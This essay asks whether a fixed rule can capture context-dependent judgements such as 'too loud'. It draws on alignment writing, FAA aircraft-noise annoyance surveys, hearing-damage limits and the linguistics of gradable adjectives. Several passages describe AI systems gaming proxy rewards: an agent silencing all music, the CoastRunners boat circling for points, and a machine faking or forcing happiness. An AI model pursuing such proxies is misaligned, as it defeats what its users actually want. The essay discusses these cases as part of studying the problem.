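# Specifying "too loud": whether fixed rules can capture context-sensitive human judgement

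## What does it mean to specify "too loud"?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as people want them to. One of the field's oldest claims is that nobody can do this by writing down what people want, because human standards depend too much on circumstances for any complete, fixed description to work. Writers on alignment usually argue this using large subjects, such as happiness or the survival of humanity, where few people agree on the standard. Loudness is a smaller subject on which to test the claim. Almost everyone can tell when a sound is too loud, few people could say exactly how, and the physical quantity behind the judgement is easy to measure.

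Suppose a household has an AI agent that controls the speakers, and a resident tells it, "Don't let it get too loud." On Saturday night there is a party, and the music reaches 75 dB(A) in the living room (decibels, weighted by frequency to approximate the ear's sensitivity). Nobody minds, and a few guests want it louder. On Sunday evening a child is asleep on the sofa, and the same music at the same level is far too loud. A few hours later, with the child still asleep, the smoke detector goes off and the agent relays the alarm through the speakers, again at 75 dB(A). This is not too loud, and if anything it is too quiet, since the alarm is meant to wake the child. The example comes from no particular author, and the figure of 75 is arbitrary.

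A cap that keeps the level *x* below some limit *L* can't capture the resident's verdict *V*, because the verdict also depends on the situation *c*. For example, *V*(75, party) is "fine" and *V*(75, sleeping child) is "too loud". No function of *x* alone can return both answers, so any *L* gives the wrong answer in one of the two situations. A rule that also considers the situation could still work. Someone could add clauses about sleeping children and alarms, but whether the list would ever be complete is an open question.

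### The terms

A specification is a description, fixed before use, that is meant to determine which outcomes or actions are acceptable. Value specification means writing down what people want in a form a machine can follow or optimise. In value learning, the machine does more of this work by inferring what people want from their choices, corrections or words.

A reward function scores outcomes, and engineers build or train a machine to maximise the score. Gabriel (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that a reinforcement learning agent tries things, receives a numerical signal and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it, so the signal defines good and bad for the agent. If the household agent earned a point for every minute below 70 dB(A), it would do best by never playing anything. The sound level is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what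 people want, which here is not to be disturbed. Gabriel gives the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game in which an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles, scored highly and never finished the race.

"What people want" is also ambiguous. Gabriel distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values, and these soon differ in the living room. Read literally, the resident's instruction covers the smoke alarm, which the resident surely did not intend. The guests who turn the music up reveal a preference for a level that may be bad for their hearing. Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that AI agents should not follow instructions extremely literally, but that leaves open which of the other five they should follow.

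People who doubt that specification can work point to three features of human standards. A standard is contextual if the judgement depends on facts other than the measured quantity, such as the place, the hour, the sound's purpose, who is listening and whether they agreed to hear it. It is tacit if people use it reliably but cannot fully state it. It is revisable if the people who hold it can change it, as they often do when they meet a new case.

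The alignment literature asserts all three more often than it demonstrates them. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, calls human goals context-dependent in passing and raises the tacit element only as a question, asking how a system could act as its operators intend when they have poor introspective access to their own criteria. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give an example. One person defends a polluting factory because it brings the community jobs, another opposes it because pollution hurts the community, and both are arguing from the same abstract value. Tzeng and Dignum also expect standards to change, for example as growing concern for the environment alters what people will accept, so a concrete definition that works today may later be out of date. Theirs is a position paper that offers examples rather than data.

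A household's judgement of what is too loud can change because its circumstances change or because it revises its standard, and the two are easy to confuse. When a baby arrives, the circumstances change, but the standard may stay the same. If the family decides after a year that music at dinner is intrusive, though nobody is asleep and nothing else is different, the standard itself has changed. A specification with a good rule for babies covers the first case but not the second.

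### Four readings of the claim

The claim that nobody can hand a machine a complete and fixed specification of human standards could mean at least four things:

- Reading A: no finite description of the judgement exists.
- Reading B: one may exist, but nobody can write it in advance.
- Reading C: somebody may write one, but no fixed one stays right.
- Reading D: even a right text does not settle its own application.

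Reading A is the boldest, and some of the people best known for making the general claim reject it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, grants that a brain has finite Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given output), so some finite message can describe every judgement its owner would make. *Value is complex and fragile*, a restatement of the same argument, adds that a complete map of a person's brain would in principle let an AI compute the person's judgements about a finite set of outcomes.

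A finite table of verdicts can exist mathematically and still be too large for any resident to fill in. Suppose the agent's microphone distinguishes 100 levels, and 20 yes-or-no facts about the situation matter. A table with a verdict for every combination has 100 × 2²⁰ entries, or about 105 million. A defender of reading A could object that the figure of 20 assumes what is in dispute, because no finite list of relevant facts exists. The argument from the brain answers that objection, since any fact that matters to the verdict has to make a difference inside a finite head. But the argument only guarantees a description of what a person *would say*, and a tired or irritable person can be wrong about whether the music is too loud.

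Value learning can work only if reading A is false. A trained neural network is a long but finite list of numbers, so if no finite description could match the human judgement, no trained network could either.

Most of these writers defend Reading B. It is a claim about foresight, so its truth may vary with who is writing, how long they have and how wide a range of cases they must cover. One could refute it for loudness by writing a text in advance that gave the right verdict in situations its writers had not thought of.

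Success there would not refute reading C. A household might draw up flawless rules in January and find them wrong by December because its members had come to feel differently. The household could amend the rules, but the specification would then no longer be fixed, so a defender of reading C could agree to this without giving up their position.

On reading D, the difficulty is deciding whether the rule's text covers a particular case. Suppose everyone accepts the rule "below 40 dB(A) when a child is asleep in the room". It may still be unclear whether a sixteen-year-old dozing in headphones counts as a sleeping child. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) notes that guidelines for AI too often describe values in non-specific language, so developers have to interpret them for the problem at hand and may do so inconsistently. This is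 good support for reading D where the text is vague. It is less clear how reading D applies to computer code, because a program always returns some answer. The agent's classifier will label the teenager as a sleeping child or not, but running it again cannot establish whether the people who wrote the rule would accept that label.

If A is true, so is B, but B can be true without A. D could be true even if the other three are false.

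### How the claim developed

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, compared automatic machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In one of his examples, the W. W. Jacobs story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money after his son dies in factory machinery. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory fills up with unsaleable bottles and bankrupts its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

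People still quote Wiener's conclusion that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". But he was writing about machines whose action is so fast and irrevocable that nobody has the information to step in before it is complete. A muted smoke alarm meets that condition, but music in a living room does not, because a resident can call out "turn it down" after a few seconds of noise. Wiener also does not assert any of the four readings. He says that incomplete communication about a purpose leads to bad results, which leaves open the possibility that somebody will one day communicate it completely.

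Yudkowsky took the thought further with an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a specified outcome occurs. In his example, your mother is trapped in a burning building. The device does not understand English, so you identify her with a photograph and specify that her distance from the centre of the building should increase. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. You add a clause against explosions, and she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each new clause records another judgement you had never needed to state, because a human rescuer would not have considered blowing up the building. The wish gradually becomes a lookup table of your verdicts on every possible course of events. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

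This is reading B, and his stated reason is that you cannot predict which of your values a given route to the goal will involve. The argument is persuasive largely because the device has no judgement of its own and can take any path that physics allows. A volume control has very few paths, so it may not need the same endless series of patches. In a preface of May 2024, Yudkowsky also complained that people misread the essay as predicting that advanced AI would fail to *understand* human values. He says that its subject is how much information it takes to describe what such a system ought to *want*. Language models evidently understand much of what people mean, but people still dispute whether this weakens the larger argument.

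Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that someone who wants an AI to promote happiness has to define happiness, a term no programming language has built in. Paraphrasing it in other human concepts does not help, because the definition must eventually be expressed in mathematical operators and addresses of memory registers. The "loud" in "too loud" is fairly easy to define this way, since a standard formula converts a microphone's readings into dB(A), but the "too" has no obvious translation.

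Bostrom uses the term "direct specification" for writing the right motives straight into a machine. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a commentary by the philosopher John Danaher, illustrates it with Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction. A powerful and literal-minded robot might obey by putting everybody into an artificial coma. One could define "harm" so that the rule forbids comas, but Danaher replies that this would leave the rule's other ambiguities in place, much as the drafters of human laws never foresee every application. He also argues that every moral rule we know of gives a monstrous answer in some case, and that people recoil from that answer because of background beliefs that a machine may not share.

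Danaher also quotes Bostrom, who thought it extremely difficult to specify how a superintelligence should behave in the world in general, since that means accounting for every trade-off in every situation. But Bostrom allowed that it might be feasible for one particular situation. Controlling the speakers in one house is a very particular situation, so the household agent is a lenient test of that claim. If nobody can specify "too loud" even there, Bostrom's concession looks too generous. If somebody can, his worry about the general case remains.

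Soares wrote his report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation, and gave one section the heading "Valuable Goals Cannot Be Directly Specified". His main exhibit is a proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard to train a system to recognise happy faces, voices and postures, and then to have a more intelligent machine produce as many of them as possible. Soares points out that the cheapest way to do so is to build vast numbers of small animatronic figures that imitate happiness. If the designers insist on real humans, the machine can drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain directly. (Hibbard later accepted that the proposal was flawed.)

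The section's heading is stronger than its argument. Soares writes that specifying value correctly by hand is "difficult if not impossible", and he assumes that value is fragile, meaning that failure along a single dimension can destroy nearly all of it. He leaves the defence of that assumption outside the scope of the paper. It is not clear that the assumption holds for loudness, where a level slightly above the ideal is usually only slightly annoying. He does offer a way round reading B. Nobody can write a formal rule for spotting a cat in a video, but engineers can train a system to do it, and perhaps they can train one to recognise what people value. He adds that recognising it would not be enough, because a machine can know what its makers intended and have no motive to do it.

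### What alignment papers mean by "values"

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) checked whether researchers who set out to align machines with human values begin by saying what values are. They took four much-cited papers on training AI systems with human preferences or feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two of the co-authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, most of which offered a choice between two positions or "not applicable".

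By their count, 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by "values", 82% used preferences in place of values, and 91% did not refer to any specific group of people whose values the system should follow. They also found that 53% treated values as static, which bears on reading C.

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The two readers of a paper agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined values, which is tolerable for a finding as lopsided as 79%. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as static or dynamic, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.13. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the rows of their table average about 70%. Their instructions also counted a paper as treating values as static if it did not explain changes in values, so an unknown share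 of the 53% consists of papers that did not address the subject. The sample was also drawn from citations of work on human preferences and feedback, so preferences were likely to feature heavily in it.

The finding about missing definitions has some independent support. McKinlay and colleagues reviewed 172 papers, found by a different search that ran to November 2023. They judged that definitions of "value alignment" in the literature were often shallow, when given at all. Their criticism is stronger because they had screened for papers that at least attempted a definition, although only one person did the coding.

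The literature on aligning machines with "human values" in general therefore offers few worked attempts at a specification that anyone could test. This isn't evidence that values resist definition, since most papers in the 2026 sample did not try to define them. Acousticians and legislators have been trying to write testable specifications for noise for decades.

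## How well does measured sound level predict annoyance?

The simplest way to specify "too loud" is to set a limit in decibels. A single limit did not work for the household agent, which has to satisfy a few people at a particular moment. An airport regulator has an easier task in one respect, because it sets a limit for thousands of people over a whole year and can accept being wrong about some of them. Whether a decibel limit is good enough for that purpose depends on how closely annoyance follows sound level, which researchers have been measuring since the 1960s.

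### From decibels to DNL

A sound level in decibels compares the pressure *p* of a sound with a reference pressure *p*₀ of 20 micropascals, roughly the faintest tone a healthy young ear can detect:

*L* = 20 log₁₀(*p* / *p*₀)

An increase of 10 dB means ten times the sound energy, and 3 dB means about twice. Because ears are less sensitive to low notes, the A-weighting in dB(A) subtracts about 19 dB from a tone at 100 Hz and nothing from one at 1,000 Hz. But this weighting is based on hearing at fairly low levels. People hear bass better at party volume than the weighting reflects, so a dB(A) reading can understate what the neighbours hear through the wall.

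Perceived loudness needs units of its own. A sound has a loudness of *P* phons if it seems as loud as a 1,000 Hz tone at *P* decibels. The sone scale comes from experiments in which listeners judged when one sound was twice as loud as another. One sone equals 40 phons, and above that point each extra 10 phons doubles the number of sones:

*S* = 2^((*P* − 40)/10)

A 1,000 Hz tone therefore has a loudness of 8 sones at 70 dB and 4 sones at 60 dB. The 10 dB reduction removes nine tenths of the energy but makes the tone sound only about half as loud. Gjestland (2019), in *Reply to Guski, Schreckenberg, Schuemer, Brink and Stansfeld*, describes a cut of about 10 dB in a recommended noise limit both as "an order of magnitude" and as "half as much noise". Both descriptions are defensible, but they would give a lay reader very different ideas of the change. Even a figure in sones doesn't establish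 whether a sound is too loud, since people can agree that its loudness has doubled and still disagree about that.

Airports make noise in bursts, all year round, so regulators need a way to add the bursts up. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the day-night average sound level, or DNL. In a statement about its survey methods, the FAA describes DNL as an energy average with a 10 dB penalty for noise at night, which runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. If every flight makes the same noise at a given house, the sum is short:

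DNL = SEL + 10 log₁₀(*N*(day) + 10 × *N*(night)) − 49.4

The sound exposure level (SEL) is the constant level that would deliver all the sound energy of one flight in one second. Subtracting 49.4 dB averages the total over the 86,400 seconds in a day. A hundred daytime flights with an SEL of 90 dB give a day-night average sound level (DNL) of 60.6 dB. Ten such flights at night give the same figure, because a 10 dB penalty makes each night flight count as ten daytime flights. A thousand daytime flights that are each 10 dB quieter also give 60.6 dB.

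DNL is already a rule that accounts for one piece of context, the time of day. It leaves out whether anybody is at home, what the flights are for and how residents feel about the airport. It also treats a few loud events and many quiet ones as interchangeable, though people may or may not find them equally annoying.

### The 1992 curve and the FAA's survey

In 1978 the acoustician Theodore Schultz combined surveys from several countries into a curve relating DNL to the share of people who were "highly annoyed" by aircraft, road or rail noise. The Federal Interagency Committee on Noise (FICON) revisited it in 1992, adding 239 data points to Schultz's 161, and fitted this formula:

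% highly annoyed = 100 / (1 + exp(11.13 − 0.141 × DNL))

At DNL 60, the exponent is 11.13 − 8.46 = 2.67. Since exp(2.67) is about 14.4, the result is 100/15.4, or 6.5%. At DNL 65, the exponent falls to 1.965 and the result rises to 12.3%. Miller, Czech and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Neighborhood Environmental Survey*, give the same constants and 12.3% figure. They also report the results of a very large survey that tested whether the curve still holds for aircraft.

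The FAA commissioned the survey. The researchers chose 20 airports from a list of 95 US airports with enough jet traffic and enough people living close by. The 20 matched the full list on region, temperature, night flights, number of flights, type of aircraft and nearby population. The researchers posted questionnaires in six waves over a year, starting in October 2015. To hide the survey's purpose, they put aircraft noise fifth in a list of 13 possible nuisances, including litter, crime and a lack of parks. The questionnaire asked how much each had bothered, disturbed or annoyed people at home over the last 12 months or so, and offered five answers: "not at all", "slightly", "moderately", "very" and "extremely". Miller and colleagues counted anyone who chose "very" or "extremely" as highly annoyed.

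Researchers for the FAA's *Neighborhood Environmental Survey* calculated the day-night average sound level (DNL) at each address rather than measuring it with microphones. They used the FAA's noise model and a year of radar tracks, scaled to the number of flights in 2015. According to the survey's web page, 7,073 of the 10,328 responses came from homes between DNL 50 and 60, and only 325 came from homes above DNL 70.

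The new national curve has the same form as the old one, with 8.4304 in place of 11.13 and 0.1397 in place of 0.141. The results are very different:

| DNL | 1992 curve | FAA survey | 95% confidence interval for the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.7% | 19.1% | 15.4–23.4% |
| 55 | 3.3% | 32.1% | 27.8–36.8% |
| 60 | 6.5% | 48.8% | 43.8–53.7% |
| 65 | 12.3% | 65.7% | 60.1–70.9% |
| 70 | 22.1% | 79.4% | 73.8–84.0% |

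The new curve is almost as steep as the old one, and on both an extra 10 dB multiplies the odds of high annoyance by about four. But the new curve has shifted by almost 19 dB toward lower sound levels. If extended below the range the survey covered, it would reach 12.3% highly annoyed at about DNL 46, which represents roughly a seventieth of the sound energy at DNL 65.

### Why the two curves differ

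This gap does not prove that human standards change. Attitudes are only one possible explanation, and the survey cannot isolate their effect.

Part of the gap arises because the 1992 curve combines noise from aircraft, cars and trains, and people tend to find aircraft more annoying at the same level. Miller and colleagues print the formulas of two international curves for aircraft noise. At DNL 65, the curve from TNO, a Dutch research organisation, gives about 28% highly annoyed, and the curve from the International Organization for Standardization gives between 29% and 37%, depending on the adjustment for aircraft. If these curves are a fair guide, limiting the comparison to aircraft would close between a quarter and a half of the gap. This estimate is rough because the curves also draw on different surveys.

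When it sought approval for the survey, the FAA said that airliners had become much quieter over thirty years while the number of flights at the busiest airports had risen significantly. These changes can offset each other in DNL, but residents may not find the result equally annoying. Miller and colleagues tested whether the number of flights mattered separately by counting those that reached at least 50 dB(A) at each address. The count had a "marginal" statistical relationship with annoyance after they allowed for DNL, but the two measures were so closely correlated that the data could hardly separate their effects.

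Survey methods also affect the results. Many of the older studies used telephone or face-to-face interviews, different scales and different questions, some of which did not mention annoyance. The cut-off alone can change the result considerably. Counting people who answer "very" or "extremely" takes in the top 40% of a five-point scale, whereas many other researchers count only people in the top 27% or 28%, which would give a lower figure for the same residents.

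A low response rate is a more obvious worry, since annoyed people have more reason to reply. Miller and colleagues report a rate of 40%. (The FAA's web page says 40,000 households received the survey, which would make it about 26%, and neither source explains the difference.) They found no sign of bias in what they knew about the addresses, but they couldn't know how annoyed the non-respondents were. If the response rate at DNL 65 matched the overall rate, and none of the non-respondents were highly annoyed, the true share of highly annoyed people would be about 26% with a 40% response rate and 17% with a 26% response rate. Both are above 12.3%, so non-response can't explain the whole gap.

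A real change in attitudes may explain some of the remaining difference. It would fit the European surveys since 2000, which Miller and colleagues describe as similar to theirs. But this can't be tested directly, because the residents of 1970 never answered the 2015 questionnaire. The survey does show that a curve the government reaffirmed in 1992 badly underestimated the share of people who called themselves very annoyed by aircraft in 2015. That is a problem for a regulator whatever the cause. It is suggestive at most for reading C, the claim that no fixed specification stays right, because a change in the kind of noise is a change in circumstances, not in the standard people apply.

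### What else decides annoyance

National averages hide large differences between airports at the same sound level. Miller and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each airport, and at DNL 55, where they had plenty of data, their coefficients give 17% of people highly annoyed around Miami and 59% around Tucson. Some of that difference may be physical, since Tucson had about 20,000 flights by military fighters in the year they modelled and Miami had three.

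The FAA chose in advance six factors that might explain such differences: climate, the number of flights visible overhead, the number that were noticeable, the number that contributed substantially to the total noise, ethnicity and local poverty. Apart from the marginal result for noticeable flights, none had a statistically significant relationship with annoyance after the researchers allowed for DNL. The test of climate was weak because it compared only 20 airports. Still, well-informed people made a serious attempt to list the relevant context beforehand and mostly failed, which is the sort of difficulty we would expect if reading B is right.

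The factors that do seem to affect annoyance are harder to map. Miller and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that age, gender, education and social status made little difference. Three attitudes had a consistently strong effect: fear of danger from the source of the noise, a belief that the authorities could control it better, and general sensitivity to noise. About 2,000 of the FAA's respondents also agreed to a telephone interview, and most of those likely to be annoyed by aircraft said aircraft had startled, frightened or woken them at home.

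Gjestland estimates that noise exposure alone accounts for only about one third of the variance in individual annoyance. Variance measures how far people's answers spread around their average, and explaining a third of it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57 between sound level and annoyance. That correlation is respectable for social science, but too weak to predict a particular person's answer well.

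An experiment near Lyon allows a closer look, and its setting is close to that of the household agent. Marquis-Favre and Morel (2015), in *A Simulated Environment Experiment on Annoyance Due to Combined Road Traffic*, invited 51 staff and students to sit in a furnished living room in groups of four or five. Loudspeakers in the garden played traffic and factory noise through a partly open window, in 16 combinations of level that lasted seven and a half minutes each. The participants read, talked or played cards, then rated their annoyance from 0 to 10. These are the shares of the variance in overall annoyance that each factor explained when the researchers analysed it separately:

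| Factor | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Noise sensitivity | 21% |
| Fear of danger from roads | 15% |
| Fear of danger from the factory | 13% |
| Level of road noise | 9% |
| Activity | 7% |
| Level of factory noise | 2% |

This ranking is only a rough guide to how much each factor matters. The road noise varied only from 44 to 53 dB(A), which limited how much of the variation in annoyance it could explain. The percentages also overlap, so they can't be added up. The figure for sensitivity looks inflated as well, because the analysis sorted 51 people into eleven groups according to their answer on sensitivity. With so few people per group, the grouping would explain about a fifth of the variation between people by chance alone. The plain correlations between sensitivity and the annoyance ratings run from 0.24 to 0.38, which means that sensitivity explains 6% to 14% of the variation. By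 that measure, sensitivity matters about as much as a 9 dB range of traffic noise, or slightly more.

The result for activity is the most interesting for "too loud" because it concerns the situation rather than the person. People reading or doing a crossword were more annoyed overall than people in conversation, who were more annoyed than people playing a game. But the participants chose their own activities, and those who chose to read may already have been easier to annoy.

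Sound level predicted annoyance even less well in a German survey of 1,971 people, though partly for reasons unrelated to the people themselves. *Noise Annoyance and Sleep Disturbance Due to Road Traffic and Railway Noise* (Benz, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed their answers, which were collected in 2018 and 2019. Annoyance correlated with noise level at 0.33 for railways and 0.18 for roads, so level explained about 11% and 3% of the variance. Annoyance at road noise correlated much more strongly with people's satisfaction with their own house or flat (−0.44), although the causation could run either way, since road noise can make people less satisfied with their homes.

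The fitted curve for road noise is very flat. Its coefficients give about 15% highly annoyed at 35 dB (the abstract says 10%, which doesn't match them) and about 27% at 65 dB, a thousandfold increase in sound energy. But Benz and colleagues could only model noise from major roads. Someone living on a busy side street would have a low modelled noise level despite having good reason to be annoyed, and every such case weakens the correlation. The response rate was also only 7.1%.

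Their main hypothesis was that the same noise level would annoy people in the countryside more than city dwellers, because rural residents expect quiet. The data did not show this for roads or railways, though the group they used for road noise included only 43 rural residents. They cite an earlier study around Frankfurt airport in which the same aircraft noise was more annoying where the background was quieter, but Miller and colleagues' review had concluded that background noise makes no important difference. Researchers agree that context matters, but they don't always agree on which parts of it matter.

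Sound level predicts average annoyance far better than it predicts an individual's annoyance. In the Lyon experiment, road noise explained 9% of the variance in individual ratings, while the combined level of the two noises explained 82% of the variance in the average ratings of the sound sequences. Averaging cancels out differences between participants, such as how nervous they are. Gjestland found a similar pattern in 11 airport surveys. A standard curve based on level alone explained more than 80% of the variation in the share of highly annoyed people across noise levels in seven of the surveys, 72% in Ho Chi Minh City, and less than a quarter in Zurich, Hanoi and Da Nang.

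### Whether a regulator can use the other factors

Gjestland, who works at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, concluded from this that the non-acoustic factors are "essentially useless for regulatory purposes", because nobody knows them in advance and an aircraft flies over sensitive and insensitive people alike. He was arguing against a 2018 World Health Organization (WHO) recommendation to keep aircraft noise below 45 dB on a scale much like DNL but with an additional, smaller penalty for evening noise. The evidence for that figure came from a review by the psychologist Rainer Guski and two colleagues.

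Guski, Schreckenberg and colleagues (2019) defended the review in *Comment on Gjestland, T. A Systematic Review of the Basis for WHO’s New Recommendation*. They accepted that noise level explains up to a third of the variance but denied that non-acoustic factors explain all the rest. They attributed another third to those factors and the last third to error. Gjestland replied, correctly, that they gave no reference for this division.

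The division matters to anyone hoping to write a better rule. If the last third is error, such as people ticking a different box on a different day, no rule could capture it. If it consists of circumstances that nobody recorded, a longer rule might capture some of it. Gjestland also notes that the aviation industry labels everything except the average sound level "non-acoustic", so the remaining two thirds include physical facts such as the number of flights and how they are spread over the day.

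The two sides also disagree about how fear of accidents affects annoyance. Gjestland had written that a strong fear can raise annoyance as much as an extra 20 dB of noise would, which would be slightly more than the entire shift between the 1992 curve and the FAA's survey. Guski and colleagues replied that he relied on work from the 1990s and that recent evidence is scarce or anecdotal.

Gjestland disagrees with Guski and colleagues about whether one curve relating sound level to annoyance can be used for every airport. Gjestland favours keeping the curve's shape fixed and shifting it along the decibel axis to fit each community, so that a single number describes how tolerant the community is. Guski and colleagues object that the shape differs from study to study, and they doubt that anyone can derive a common curve. The FAA's survey, published two years later, supports their objection about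 shape, because Miller and colleagues tried a one-parameter model of this kind on the data and found a statistically significant lack of fit.

Gjestland has the stronger argument on one disputed point about the quality of the evidence. More than a quarter of the data behind the WHO's figure came from a study called HYENA, and he shows that a group campaigning against noise at Heathrow wrote to its members urging them to take part, which is a bad way to recruit a sample.

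His claim about regulation is partly right, because no authority can route aircraft around people with sensitive temperaments. But some of the factors are known in advance. An authority knows when it is about to open a runway, and Guski and colleagues treat rapid change at an airport as a characteristic that could affect annoyance. It can also address the belief that it isn't trying very hard to reduce noise. The argument is weaker still for a machine in a single house, because a household agent may well have information that an aviation regulator can't, such as who is asleep.

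### Hearing damage

Numerical limits work much better for hearing damage than for annoyance, because hearing damage has little to do with anyone's opinion. Intense sound destroys the sensory cells of the inner ear, and they don't grow back. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) recommends that workers get no more than 85 dB(A) averaged over eight hours. Every extra 3 dB doubles the sound energy, so NIOSH halves the permitted time, which allows four hours at 88 dB(A), one hour at 94 and 15 minutes at 100.

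A rule like this needs only the sound's level and duration, not its purpose or the listener's attitude to it. Loud music damages a guest's hearing in much the same way whether they love it or hate it. If the resident had said "don't let it damage anyone's hearing", an engineer could have given the household agent a workable specification in advance, and the party at 75 dB(A) would easily have met it.

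Even so, someone had to choose the limit of 85 dB(A), because ears differ in how easily noise damages them and any limit protects some workers and not others. In 1998 NIOSH estimated that about 8% of workers would suffer significant hearing loss from 40 years at 85 dB(A), beyond the loss that comes with age, and about 25% from 40 years at 90. The legal limit in most US workplaces is 90, and it rises by 5 dB each time the exposure time is halved. Measurement can establish these percentages, but someone still has to decide what percentage is acceptable. Once they have decided, a fixed limit works in nearly every case, but a DNL limit for annoyance does not.

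### The DNL 65 threshold

DNL 65 entered US federal policy in 1976 as the level above which aircraft noise counts as significant for homes. In 1979 Congress told the FAA to choose a single measure of aircraft noise, and in 1981 the FAA adopted DNL and included the 65 threshold in its guidelines on which land is suitable for housing. According to Miller and colleagues, several researchers in the 1970s, including Schultz, suggested 65 as the "practical, feasible" threshold for residential areas. The figure therefore reflected a judgement about what airports could achieve as well as about when people find aircraft too loud.

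In August 2023 the FAA's *Neighborhood Environmental Survey Frequently Asked Questions* page stated that the survey's results "do not change current policy". By then the agency had begun a wider review of its noise policy, covering whether to keep DNL as the main measure and 65 dB as the threshold. The threshold is used both for housing and for environmental assessments, where a rise of 1.5 dB at that level counts as a significant effect.

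The FAA (2024) summarised the 4,857 public comments sent on the review between May and October 2023, of which 4,608 came from individuals and 249 from organisations. They can't replace a survey, because the commenters were self-selected and 643 of the comments endorsed the same letter. The most common complaint came from people who live under flight paths but outside the DNL 65 boundary, where the official threshold implies that noise is not a significant problem. Several community groups asked for a threshold of DNL 55. Groups also proposed a separate measure for people under flight paths, which would count flights louder than the local background noise.

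Industry groups did not rule out a change, but they first wanted a cost estimate and more research on whether another measure predicts annoyance better. Many airports pointed out how much they had invested in planning around 65 decibels. A fixed number is hard to revise once people have planned around it, even if the evidence behind it has changed.

Both sides asked the FAA to say whether the threshold is meant to limit annoyance, protect health or do something else. As of September 2024, the agency was still considering whether it needed to replace DNL 65.

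## What does "too" add to "loud"?

People asked the FAA what the DNL 65 threshold is for, which is a natural question about any noise limit. A sound can be loud without getting in the way of anything, but when someone calls it too loud, it usually makes sense to ask "too loud for what?" Linguists have studied both "too" and "loud" closely, and their work helps to separate the part of "too loud" that varies with the situation from the part that stays fixed.

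### The threshold for "loud"

"Loud" is a gradable adjective, which means that things can be loud to different degrees. Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, analyse such adjectives in two parts. A measure function gives each thing a degree on a scale, such as a cost in dollars or a level in decibels. The adjective then applies if that degree meets a standard, or threshold, *θ*:

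*x* is loud if level(*x*) ≥ *θ*

The threshold comes from a comparison class, the set of things against which people are measuring *x*. Kennedy and McNally's example is the sentence "The Mars Pathfinder mission was expensive." The sentence is false in a conversation about missions to outer space, because Pathfinder was cheap for one. It is true in a conversation about things called "Pathfinder", which include compasses and mountain bikes. The mission's cost and the meaning of "expensive" are the same in both conversations. Similarly, talk at 60 dB(A) is loud for a library but quiet for a bar.

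Some adjectives depend much less on a comparison class. *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention* (Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) contrasts relative adjectives such as "long" with absolute ones such as "straight" and "empty", whose scales have an end point that can act as the threshold. "Silent" looks like an absolute adjective too, and a resident who said "keep the speakers silent" would leave the household agent little to interpret. Even absolute adjectives can be used loosely. A theatre owner complaining to a band's manager can call the theatre empty when a few seats were taken, but shouldn't say the same to a detective asking whether a suspect was in the audience.

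Speakers seldom mention the comparison class, so listeners have to work it out. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) points out that when someone says of a basketball player that "he is tall", it may be unclear whether they mean tall for a person or tall for a basketball player. Philosophers disagree about what determines the right class. The usual answer is the speaker's intention, but *Metasemantics without semantic intentions* (2022) defends the view that a salient comparison class sets the standard. The difference could matter for the household agent, which would have to guess the resident's intention but might be able to identify a salient class from the room and the conversation.

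### Borderline cases and the sorites

A comparison class still doesn't give an exact threshold. Xiang and colleagues imagine a garden shop with poles from 1 to 3 metres long, in steps of 1 centimetre, each with its length clearly marked. A customer will call some of the poles long and others not long, and will be unwilling to say either about the ones in between. These are borderline cases, and more measurement won't settle them, because the customer already knows every length. A decibel meter on the living-room wall would leave the household with the same sort of difficulty. (Vagueness of this kind differs from open texture, the possibility that a term meets a case its definition does not settle, however well defined it has been so far.)

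Borderline cases lead to the ancient sorites paradox. A sound of 90 dB(A) is clearly loud for a library. One decibel is about the smallest difference most people can hear, so it seems that if a sound is loud, a sound one decibel quieter is also loud. Applying this rule sixty times leads to the conclusion that 30 dB(A), roughly the level of a whisper, is loud for a library. That conclusion is false, even though no single step looks wrong.

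One response assumes that an exact threshold exists but that people are unsure where it is. Suppose a listener knows that the threshold lies between 30 and 90 dB(A) and thinks each of the sixty one-decibel gaps is equally likely to contain it. Each step then has a 59/60 (about 98%) probability of being correct, which explains why it is so hard to reject. But the threshold must lie in one of the gaps, so the probability that all sixty steps are correct is zero. Someone who denies that an exact threshold exists won't accept this solution, though it may still describe well how people reason.

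A legislator can block the paradox by setting a numerical limit. If the limit is 65 dB(A), 66 is forbidden and 65 is permitted, even if nobody can hear much difference. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, draw the same contrast between "around" and "between". If 19 counts as "around 30", it is hard to deny that 18 does, whereas 20 is between 20 and 30 and 19 is not.

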